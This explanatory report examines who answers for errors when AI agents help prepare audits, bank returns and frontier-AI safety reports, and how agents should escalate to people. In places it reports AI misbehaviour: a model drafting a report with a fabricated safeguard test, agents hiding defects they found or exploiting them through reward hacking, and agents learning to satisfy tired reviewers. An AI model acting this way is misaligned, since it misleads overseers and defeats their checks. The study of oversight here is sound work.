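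The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It discusses how banks should develop, validate and monitor such models, including those they buy from suppliers. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

One return could therefore contain figures from systems the guidance covers and from systems it doesn't. If a statistical model estimates loan losses and an AI agent copies the estimate into the Call Report, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. The agent could still make the report wrong by putting a sound estimate in the wrong row.

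Banks still have duties when they use AI agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post from the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote in the SR 26-2 guidance that says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools outside the guidance's scope. The laws on accurate returns also apply, whatever software a bank uses.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. KPMG (2026) explained in an alert that regulators could still criticise a bank if poor risk management led to unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of the law. An examiner who found the misclassified construction loan could therefore object to the inaccurate return, but could not cite the guidance as a rule on how the bank should have tested its agent.

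The exclusion has a reasonable basis, because methods for validating a loan-loss model, such as comparing its forecasts with later defaults, do not transfer easily to an agent that reads documents and chooses its next step. But banks can already use such agents, and each bank must now decide for itself what testing is enough. In April the regulators said they planned to request information soon about banks' use of AI, including agents.

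### Reports and audits by AI developers

AI developers now have reporting duties of their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most computationally intensive models and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it at least once a year. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes any role outside evaluators played. They must also submit summaries to the state of their assessments of risks from using the models internally.

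Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

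California does not require a named officer to certify these reports, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and an independent auditor to check the developer each year.

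SB 53 has no provision on using AI to prepare the reports, and New York's amended law follows it closely. The exception for reasonable statements could still matter if a developer's own model drafts a safety report that includes a successful safeguard test that never happened. The developer might sincerely believe the report but would have a weak claim to have acted reasonably if nobody had checked the draft against the test records.

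Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that this is the first such requirement in a US state. It is less clear how far these auditors could rely on AI agents. An agent might search thousands of test logs for results that the developer left out. But if the auditor used the developer's own model for this, the audit would partly depend on the system being audited.

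### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is more explicit about the duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and watch for malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. The article specifically mentions automation bias.

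Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require rechecking a set share of outputs. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match from these systems before anyone acts on it.

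Article 14 does not apply yet. Cooley reported that the EU postponed it with an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It will apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It will apply to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

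Most audit and reporting tools will remain outside Article 14 even then. Euronews (2025) gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. Annex III mainly lists decisions that affect people's safety or rights, and does not include auditing accounts or preparing company reports. An agent that compares the pump maker's invoices with its contracts would not normally be high-risk.

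A tool is more likely to be high-risk under the Act if it evaluates individuals. A bank's agent would probably be high-risk if the bank meant it to assess the creditworthiness of individual borrowers, even if the results also went into a supervisory return. An internal audit tool that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour could also be high-risk, as could a public body's tool that decides who is eligible for benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

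The provider of a high-risk system must also sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The declaration covers the system's design, not the accuracy of reports prepared with it.

The table compares these attestations with the review that each rule specifies.

| Report or statement | Who attests | What they attest | Review the rule specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
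| US annual and quarterly reports, section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | No material misstatement to their knowledge; responsibility for controls | Officers review the report and evaluate controls |
| US reports with financial statements, section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Full legal compliance and fair presentation | No separate procedure |
| US annual report on controls, section 404 | Management, plus the outside auditor at larger companies | Whether controls over financial reporting are effective | Annual assessment |
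| US bank Call Report | Finance chief and two or three directors | Report is correct and follows the instructions, to their knowledge and belief | Directors examine the report |
| California frontier AI reports, SB 53 | No named officer; the developer is liable for false statements | No separate certificate | Annual review of the framework; no compulsory outside audit |
| New York frontier AI reports, RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer publishes and files them | Its safety framework and critical incidents | No annual independent audit |
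| Illinois frontier AI audit, SB 315, from 2028 | Independent auditor | Findings of the audit | Annual independent audit |
| EU declaration for a high-risk AI system | Provider of the system | System meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight | Provider completes the required conformity assessment |

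## Who is responsible when AI-assisted work is wrong

Suppose the pump maker's year-end accounts include £1.2 million that one customer owes. Auditors often test such a debt by checking whether the customer paid it after the year end. The audit firm gives this job to an AI agent, which should match each debt to a payment on a bank statement. For this customer, the agent instead finds the amount on a spreadsheet from the pump maker's finance staff and marks the debt as paid. The spreadsheet lists both received and expected payments. A staff reviewer sees that the name and amount agree and passes the item. The customer is insolvent and will never pay. The accounts therefore overstate profit by more than the £1 million the auditor set as material, and the partner signs a clean opinion.

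### Five parties to one error

The staff reviewer could have opened the document behind the match and sent the work back. If the workpaper named the spreadsheet as the source, a careful reviewer would have noticed that it was not a bank statement. If the workpaper showed only an amount, a date and a tick, the reviewer would have had to search the agent's log to find the problem. The professional duty is the same in both cases. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* cites a statement from the CCAB, a group of UK and Irish accountancy bodies, that AI tools do not diminish an accountant's personal responsibility. A professional body could therefore investigate the reviewer. But the pump maker's contract is with the firm, so the reviewer is unlikely to pay damages.

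The engagement partner, who leads the audit, decided how closely to supervise the team and could have refused to sign. Nobody would expect the partner to check every match, but the partner could have asked how many receivables the agent had matched to the client's own documents. The FRC holds both the partner and the firm fully responsible for audit quality. *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Kingsley Napley, adds that this remains true however autonomous the tool becomes.

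The audit firm had the most control. It chose the agent, wrote its instructions, tested it and set the reviewer's workload. A fixed rule to accept only bank statements, of the kind the FRC recommends, would have stopped this match before anyone reviewed it. The firm could also have found the weakness by testing the agent on files that contained both a bank statement and a client's list, or by monitoring the agent's errors after release. In law, the firm owes the pump maker reasonable care and skill, and it generally has to pay for its employees' negligence. An agent is not an employee, but the firm promised a careful audit and cannot excuse a careless one by showing that the agent made the mistake.

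If the firm bought the agent, or the language model inside it, a vendor controlled how the model behaved, when it changed and what its logs recorded. The vendor might have known that the model tends to accept any document with a matching amount, even though it knew nothing about the pump maker. There may be several vendors. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, describes how one workflow can combine a model, an orchestrator, a search system and other tools from different companies, which makes it hard to tell who controlled a particular decision.

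A vendor's main duties come from its contract with the audit firm, and software contracts commonly cap damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whose maker can be liable without fault. But it covers harm to individuals, such as injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help an investor whose only loss was money.

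The pump maker's staff were best placed to know the truth, because they made the spreadsheet and could have compared it with the bank account at any time. The directors are responsible for the accounts, and under the UK's Companies Act 2006 it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly give an auditor misleading information. If the finance staff clearly labelled the spreadsheet as a list of received and expected payments, they may not have misled anyone, but the directors would still have published accounts that were wrong.

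### Preventing, answering and paying

The person who could have prevented an error, the person who must answer for it and the person who must pay for it may be different people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defines answerability as being open to a demand for reasons. An answerable person can justify their conduct by showing that it was not a fault, or excuse it by accepting the fault but showing that blame would be unfair. Blame is appropriate only if both replies fail. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of liability, or who must compensate whom.

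In the pump audit, the partner must answer for the incorrect match even though the reviewer was better placed to catch it. The reviewer might have a good excuse, such as having two hours to check 300 matches with no links to the source documents. The vendor might have prevented the error with a better model, but only the audit firm, as the vendor's customer, can readily demand an explanation from it.

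An investor who bought shares after reading the accounts may get no compensation from the auditor. Since the House of Lords decided *Caparo Industries v Dickman* in 1990, auditors in the UK have generally owed their duty of care to the company and its shareholders as a group, rather than to individual investors. If the company sues the auditor, a court can reduce the damages to reflect the company's own carelessness.

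Baum and colleagues also argue that a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The partner, the firm and the vendor can each owe a full account of the same error, but a court still has to decide how much each of them pays in damages.

### How jurors judge auditors who relied on AI

In the United States, a jury may decide whether an auditor was negligent. Several experiments have tested how mock jurors treat auditors who used software. These experiments are less relevant to England, where judges almost always decide such cases without a jury.

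Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied how auditors follow up on exceptions, the unusual items that data analysis often flags in large numbers. Jurors judged the auditors more negligent when AI chose which exceptions to investigate than when human members of the audit team chose them.

An older experiment by Lowe and colleagues had results more favourable to auditors who relied on decision aids, which are software tools that recommend a judgement. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held auditors less responsible for an audit failure if they had followed its incorrect recommendation. They held auditors more responsible for overriding the aid than for not using one. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to how responsible jurors held the auditors. In medicine, Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes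 a study in which potential jurors favoured doctors who followed AI advice that turned out to be wrong.

Jurors may be more forgiving of an auditor who takes advice from a proven tool than of one who uses a tool to select what people will examine. This is only a guess, because the studies used different technologies and cases. If Lowe's result also holds for AI agents, a reviewer who wrongly overrides a reliable agent would get more blame than one who accepts the agent's mistake. That would discourage the scepticism that auditing standards require.

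Jurors can also be swayed by things that have little to do with the quality of the audit. *Shifting Human/Technology Agency and Auditor Legal Liability* (Kipp, Mauldin and Snow, 2020) varied whether people or an autonomous system processed the client's transactions. The amount of testing the auditor had done was related to how far jurors thought the auditor had caused the failure only when people processed them. When the system did, jurors' views were related instead to their general optimism about technology. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts* (Libby and Witz, 2024) found in two experiments that an auditor's apparent conflict of interest affected jurors less if AI had performed the procedures. But a firm with a conflict of interest can choose the AI's instructions and decide which of its findings to pursue.

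Some people also blame the AI itself, which cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign this blame when told that the law does not allow it. They asked 199 people in the US to judge several cases, including one in which an AI system deleted business data that the victim had not backed up. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that supplied the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

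Three participants initially divided the blame for one case in the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another spread it among the other three roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell. Of all the responses that had blamed the AI, 73% moved some of its share to the victim or user, and 27% gave them more than a proportional share.

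In an audit, the audit firm would be the user and the vendor the supplier. A jury that reasoned this way could make the audit firm pay for a fault in the vendor's model. But none of the cases involved an audit, and participants decided without a trial or a discussion with other jurors. Regulators might also judge differently, since they compare the audit file with professional standards.

### Holding the signatory responsible

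Regulators hold both the person who signs and the firm responsible. Partners who know they can't use AI as a defence have good reason to ask hard questions before signing. They can also act on the answers by demanding more tests, keeping the agent out of the audit or refusing to give a clean opinion. The rule works even when nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. If an agent contains parts from four companies, each can plausibly blame the others, but the regulator can still hold the signer and the firm responsible. Officers who certify a company's accounts are in a similar position.

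Critics can reply that people may be unable to carry out a duty they are given. A partner who fears a penalty may ask for more review, but this will not make the agent's log any easier to read. Luck also plays a large part in who is penalized, because two partners might supervise the same agent in the same way when only one of them has a client with an insolvent customer.

Auditing standards partly address this objection. They require only reasonable assurance, so an audit can reach a wrong opinion without being deficient, and a regulator can judge the partner's supervision rather than the outcome. But holding the partner responsible does not establish what caused the error. If the regulator only fines the partner, the agent may keep matching receivables to clients' spreadsheets in the firm's other audits.

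### The reviewer as a moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that companies are putting users of AI agents in the position Elish described. To intervene effectively, users need control over an agent, such as a pause button. They also need to understand what the agent can do and see what it is doing, so that they can tell when to intervene.

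Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists discovered the mistake only when they examined the method. The reviewer in the pump audit had the same difficulty, because the amount was right but the source was wrong.

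Checking an agent's method can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A reviewer checking 300 receivables could not read that much for each one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of AI agents weakens over time. People who approve a long series of mostly correct outputs stop paying close attention, and people who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that looks convincing to a tired reviewer. This position paper draws mainly on research into other kinds of work, so it gives reasons to expect these problems in auditing but does not measure them there.

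Mitchell and colleagues argue that using an agent differs from using a search engine because people must authorise actions within a long and changing plan, rather than just evaluate results. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant known errors to test whether the reviewers are still alert. Nobody who benefits from approving an output should review it. In an audit, that might rule out a manager whose bonus depends on finishing within budget.

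On this view, the organisation that deploys the agent has the main duty, because it decides how much time, training and authority reviewers have. Passi and Singh also want the companies that build agents to make it easy to trace each part of an output to the steps that produced it.

However, auditors are trained professionals, and sometimes they are at fault. If the workpaper named the spreadsheet and the reviewer had time to look at it, the reviewer failed at a basic part of the job by passing the match. Making only the firm answerable would also give individual accountants less reason to resist an employer who wanted them to approve poor work, and a large firm may treat an occasional fine as a cost of doing business.

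Passi and Singh argue that an organisation should not give users responsibility without the means to carry it out. They do not claim that users have no responsibility. Before penalising the reviewer, a regulator could therefore ask whether a competent person with the same screen, training and time would probably have caught the error. If not, most of the blame belongs to the firm.

### Setting limits in advance

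Baum and colleagues doubt that better conditions for reviewers would be enough, because approving each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of using one, and checking overall results only occasionally may be too late. They propose adding "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person in charge specifies its goals, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter and when it must hand control to a person. Afterwards, that person inspects what the agent did and revises the instructions.

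Their main example is an agent that manages an academic's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, so no single decision reveals that over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students who want supervision. The same approach could work for receivables. The firm could specify that only a bank statement proves payment and that the agent must refer anything else to a person, then count the matches by type of source. A reviewer might overlook one spreadsheet but would find it hard to miss a report that 40 of 300 matches relied on the client's own documents.

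This approach also helps show where a failure occurred. If the firm never specified which documents counted as proof, it gave poor instructions. If it did specify them and the software ignored the rule, the vendor must answer for it. If the records showed 40 bad matches and nobody looked, the firm failed to inspect the records. Baum and colleagues argue that even if everyone acted properly and something unforeseeable went wrong, the person in charge must still answer for the harm because they had the chance to take precautions. That person owes an explanation but does not deserve blame.

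The rule about bank statements is much easier to write after the error than before it. The scientists whom Passi and Singh observed debated how much to tell an agent in advance, because it had to guess at the method if they wrote too little, but writing too much meant doing much of the thinking for it. Baum and colleagues expect people to improve the instructions over repeated use, which is reasonable for an agent that arranges meetings. But an auditor cannot easily take back an opinion that investors have already relied on, so an audit firm would need to do much of this learning on past audits, before the agent affects a real opinion.

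Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written limits and inspection records can create an illusion of control. Their account covers only a single person in charge, not institutions or several people who share the role. In an audit firm, though, a central team may write the agent's limits while a partner answers for the result. They suggest that current agents do not meet the conditions their approach requires, and that organisations should delay using high-risk agents until those conditions are met.

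Limits set in advance are most useful for large numbers of small items. They are a weaker reason to skip review of a £1.2 million receivable, because an error in it alone could make the accounts materially wrong and opening one bank statement takes a couple of minutes.

### Authority, time, competence and records

The three views differ on who should be held responsible first, but each depends on people having the authority, time, competence and records to do what it requires.

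A reviewer with authority can reject all the agent's matches and delay the audit opinion, even if this makes a manager miss a deadline. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its access to other systems or order it to repeat the work. Under anticipatory oversight, someone must also have the power to change the agent's instructions when a fault is found during inspection.

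A reviewer with two hours to check 300 matches has 24 seconds for each. If opening and reading a source document takes two minutes, checking all 300 matches would take ten hours. A firm may reasonably decide to check a sample instead, but it should then accept that the firm, not the reviewer, made that choice.

Competence includes knowing why a bank statement is better evidence of payment than a client's list, and knowing that the agent may confuse the two. The people who set the agent's limits need this knowledge as much as the reviewer does. The partner needs enough of it to ask useful questions before signing.

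The records should show which file the agent used, where the file came from, which instructions and model version the agent was running, who approved the match and what that person could see. Without these records, the firm cannot tell whether the reviewer ignored a warning or was never shown one. The vendor may hold some of them, so Passi and Singh advise organisations to make access to the records and the right to an independent assessment conditions of adopting an agent.

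Detailed records reduce privacy. Bank statements can reveal employees' salaries and customers' details, so Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access by role and setting different retention periods for routine data and regulatory evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting data on reviewers' behavior is also a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. A reviewer who knows that the firm times each approval may leave a bank statement open for two minutes without reading it.

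## How and when an AI agent should escalate to a person

An audit firm that uses AI agents has to decide in advance when an agent should stop and hand a decision to a person. It can set a fixed control point, write rules about which items an agent must escalate, or have the agent report when it is unsure. These triggers miss different errors, so most firms will need all of them.

### Control points, rules and reported doubt

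A control point stops the work whether or not anything looks wrong, so it suits actions that are hard to undo. For instance, once an agent has sent the pump maker a list of the sixty invoices it will test, the company's staff know which ones to fix before the test. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that escalating after an irreversible action can help people respond to the damage but does not replace a control point before it. Only seven of the 63 public artifacts in that study clearly described escalation.

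A rule sends an item to a person based on something ordinary software can check, such as its amount, the type of account or a missing document. A firm might require escalation of every receivable above £500,000, every manual entry to revenue in the last week of the year, and every payment match with no bank statement behind it. The insolvent customer's £1.2 million debt would have triggered two of these rules, however confident the agent was. But a £500,000 threshold would miss 200 missing discounts of £9,000 each, which add up to £1.8 million, and anyone who knows the threshold can keep fraudulent items just below it.

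An agent that reports when it is unsure can escalate cases that no rule describes, such as a discount clause with two plausible readings, but only if it detects the ambiguity.

### The FRC's contract-review example

The FRC describes a hypothetical tool that helps auditors choose which revenue contracts to test. The tool splits each contract into numbered passages, and a language model then extracts content that may indicate risk. Some of this is clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit, and the tool just records whether it is there. Other content requires judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, which affects when the company can record the revenue. The model evaluates each of these indicators with a separate prompt.

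Ordinary software then combines the indicators into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold. The FRC gives no weights, but suppose a refund clause adds 3 points, a long term adds 2, an uncertain price adds up to 5, and the threshold is 5. A pump contract with a refund clause and a long term scores exactly 5, so the auditor tests it only if the model also finds some uncertainty in the price.

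The prompts instruct the model to ask for human judgement when it is unsure what to extract or how to evaluate it. An auditor could therefore settle the question about the price before the software calculates the score. The firm gives auditors criteria for these decisions. Before releasing the tool, it also tests whether the model escalates deliberately ambiguous cases.

The auditor reviews whether the results as a whole fit what the team knows about the company, rather than checking each classification, and watches for signs of wider problems while testing the selected contracts. The FRC therefore considers the tool's accuracy in testing a good proxy for its accuracy in use. This is reasonable as long as clients' contracts resemble the contracts used to test the tool. If the pump maker's contracts do not, the model may misclassify a backdated discount as a fixed price with high confidence.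 The contract would get a low score, the model would not escalate it, and probably nobody would open it.

The firm can lower the threshold so that auditors test more contracts. To decide how far to lower it, the firm needs to weigh the extra work against the errors it would prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule is to review an item when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the item contains an error, d is the reviewer's detection rate, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss a review is expected to prevent.

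Suppose an error would cost £50,000, a review costs £200, and the reviewer finds 60% of errors. If the chance of an error is 3%, the review is worth £900 and the firm should do it. If the chance is 0.5%, the review is worth only £150 and the firm should skip it. But if the reviewer found 90% of errors, that second review would be worth £225 and the firm should do it. Training reviewers or giving them links to the source documents can therefore improve reviews and also make more of them worth doing.

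DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a version of this rule for a reviewer who is always right. With the same costs, an agent should escalate any item on which it is less than 99.6% likely to be correct. The threshold is this high because errors are so costly. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), in an experiment on content moderation, set the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying for only on items more likely to be wrong than right.

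The rule treats each item separately, so it undervalues reviews that could expose errors in other items. If an agent has misread a contract template that 200 customers signed, a reviewer who finds one mistake can lead the team to the other 199. Harm to investors or to the firm's reputation is also hard to price. The rule applies only where the firm has a choice, so a partner cannot use cost as a reason to skip a review that auditing standards require.

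### Measuring the errors that nobody escalated

The greatest difficulty is that the firm may not know p, the probability of error. Suppose an agent reports a 0.5% chance of error on each of 1,000 items, but the true figure is 3%. The firm follows the rule and reviews none of them. It saves £200,000 in review costs but misses 18 errors that reviewers would have caught, which cost it £900,000, for a net loss of £700 an item. If the agent instead reports 3% when the true figure is 0.5%, the firm loses only £50 an item on unnecessary reviews. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises costs, but with these figures overconfidence is 14 times as expensive as underconfidence.

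A firm can't detect this problem from escalated items, because the costly errors are among the items that the agent passed. It can measure them by having people review a random sample of passed items. Suppose reviewers check 300 and find six errors, or 2%. Since reviewers find only some of the errors, this 2% estimates p × d, the quantity used in the rule. Reviewing each remaining item would be worth about £1,000. Even allowing for sampling error, the value is probably at least £350, so the firm should review more of them. To estimate p, the firm would divide the 2% by the detection rate, which gives 3.3% if reviewers find 60% of errors.

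A firm that wants to review less needs a larger sample to justify it. With these costs, skipping review makes sense only if reviewers would find errors in fewer than 0.4% of items. To be 95% confident of that, the firm would need to check about 750 items and find no errors, which would cost £150,000. Few single audits could cover that cost, but a firm that uses the same agent for hundreds of similar clients could pool the results. Reviewers might check less carefully if they knew the agent was confident, so the firm should mix the random items with escalated ones without labelling them.

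*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a model was wrong when it was highly confident. JEV, a model that judges other models' answers, was wrong 2.1% of the time on one benchmark and 6.5% on another when it was at least 90% confident. Using more labelled examples to set the confidence threshold can reduce both errors and escalations. In a simulation, JEV passed its uncertain cases to a stronger model, GPT-6. With 96 labelled examples, it typically escalated 32% of cases and 5.2% of results were wrong. With 384 examples, it escalated 13% of cases and the error rate fell to 2.9%.

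### Whether language models know when to defer

Researchers have tested models' confidence directly and have also withheld information to see whether models ask for it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict known human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether people considered a comment toxic. Each model then chose to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers usually told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from the same company. An audit firm that switched models could therefore see a large change in how often cases are escalated, even with the same instructions.

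Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. Averages could be misleading. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on comments.

Models can learn the arithmetic of the escalation rule fairly easily, but estimating how likely a prediction is to be right is much harder for them. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, it made the better choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, became almost perfect after training on worked examples of the calculation, but only when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and at the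 same four-to-one ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

Models can also be overconfident on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then judge the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% succeeded. When told to look for bugs instead of checking correctness, the models rated 45% of failed solutions as likely successes, down from 72%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this mostly lowered confidence in good and bad solutions alike.

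*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for five models that answered difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of right and wrong answers, the models' stated confidence scored 0.85 at the end of the task, against 0.51 to 0.58 for the finished programs in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. The type of task may explain the gap, since an agent can often check a short factual answer against a web page, while a program can look right and still fail. Audits include both kinds of work. An agent can check a payment against a bank statement, but an estimate of future bad debts can look reasonable and be wrong.

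Both studies found that an agent's confidence was a poor guide partway through a task. In the study by Li and colleagues, no measure scored above 0.60 at the halfway point, partly because agents often abandoned one line of search for another. A firm would do better to ask for an agent's confidence after the agent finishes an item, and to put a fixed control point before any risky action the agent takes before then.

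Agents also tend not to ask for information they lack. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks, each with several gaps or contradictions that an agent could resolve only by asking a simulated colleague. Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task, so these pass rates are lower than ordinary work would produce. But even the best model on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 61% of the gaps. When it could read the task description but not explore the database, it found 11%. An agent that asks questions only at the start of an audit would probably miss many important ones.

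Newer models still ask too little. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) tested nine models on office tasks with missing or conflicting information. On the harder tasks, eight of the nine never asked the simulated user anything, and on easier ones models sometimes reached the right answer by guessing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases where users wanted information and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, only 24% of questions concerned something the user had left out, and more than half were about requirements the user had already stated.

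*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about the facts that affect a decision. Four leading models made plans such as delivery routes and staff rotas while a simulated manager held back some facts. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, but also 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference.

An agent may also find a problem and not report it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that models usually detected a defect in their task but rarely mentioned it in their answers. Giving them a reporting tool led to more reports. Adding a written policy to the tool worked best and stopped six of eight models from exploiting the defect to pass the task. An audit firm could similarly give its agents a "refer to a person" option and state when to use it.

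None of these experiments used audit files, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often an audit agent would fail to escalate. The results are still good reason to have triggers for escalation other than the agent's own reported doubt.

### What an escalation should contain

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a reviewer who receives only a risk score must either repeat the agent's search or trust the score. An escalation should therefore include the evidence, the agent's proposed action and the remaining doubt. For the £1.2 million receivable, the agent could link to the bank statements and the relevant row of the client's spreadsheet, propose treating the debt as unpaid, and ask the reviewer whether any other evidence shows that the customer can pay.

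An agent that escalates to a person needs to ask a specific question. Tang and colleagues studied 19 people in the manager's role and found that 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An agent that asks only "Is this right?" may be told that its plan is wrong but not why.

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for joint work by people and agents, has agents record a reason for each escalation, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on the agent's authority. These reasons can reveal problems elsewhere. For example, if half of the escalations about the pump maker are for missing delivery notes, the team should ask the company for all the notes at once.

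A person's authority to stop the work is of little use if the agent continues when nobody replies. CHAP lets an agent ask a minor question and use a default answer if it gets no reply within a set time. This is sensible for the layout of a workpaper, but for an audit judgement the only safe default is to leave the item open. Approval should also have limits, as in a design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), where the system carries out only the exact action that the person approved.

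### Who should receive it

Each escalation needs one named owner. *EAIR* (2026), which studies the risks of using several agents in one organisation, describes a difficult contract that passes between procurement, legal and finance. Everyone in the approval chain signs, but nobody does the special review the contract needs.

In an audit, the person who handles an escalated item should depend on the problem. A junior auditor can chase a missing delivery note, a manager can interpret an unusual discount clause, and suspected fraud should go to the partner. A second AI agent can help sort escalated items but should not close serious ones alone, since *Audit Without Verification* (2026) found that an AI auditor often endorsed other agents' false alarms.

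### When reviewers get too many escalations

Even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm a team. If an agent wrongly flags 1% of the pump maker's 40,000 invoices, reviewers will get 400 false alarms. At 20 minutes each, checking them will take more than 130 hours.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identified approval fatigue, the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues described, as a core weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

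*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewer fatigue with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until it reached a set number of reviews, its capacity, and became less reliable with each review after that. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating 64% of actions let through 42%. This result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so it does not show how quickly real reviewers tire.

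The cost rule can lead to the same mistake if the firm treats the detection rate as fixed. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items, each with a 3% chance of error, and finds 60% of the errors. This prevents £90,000 of expected losses. The firm then adds 200 items, each with a 0.7% chance of error. Reviewing each one appears worthwhile because it would prevent £210 of expected losses and cost £200. But if the extra work halves the detection rate to 30%, the firm spends another £40,000 on review and all 300 reviews prevent only £66,000 of expected losses.

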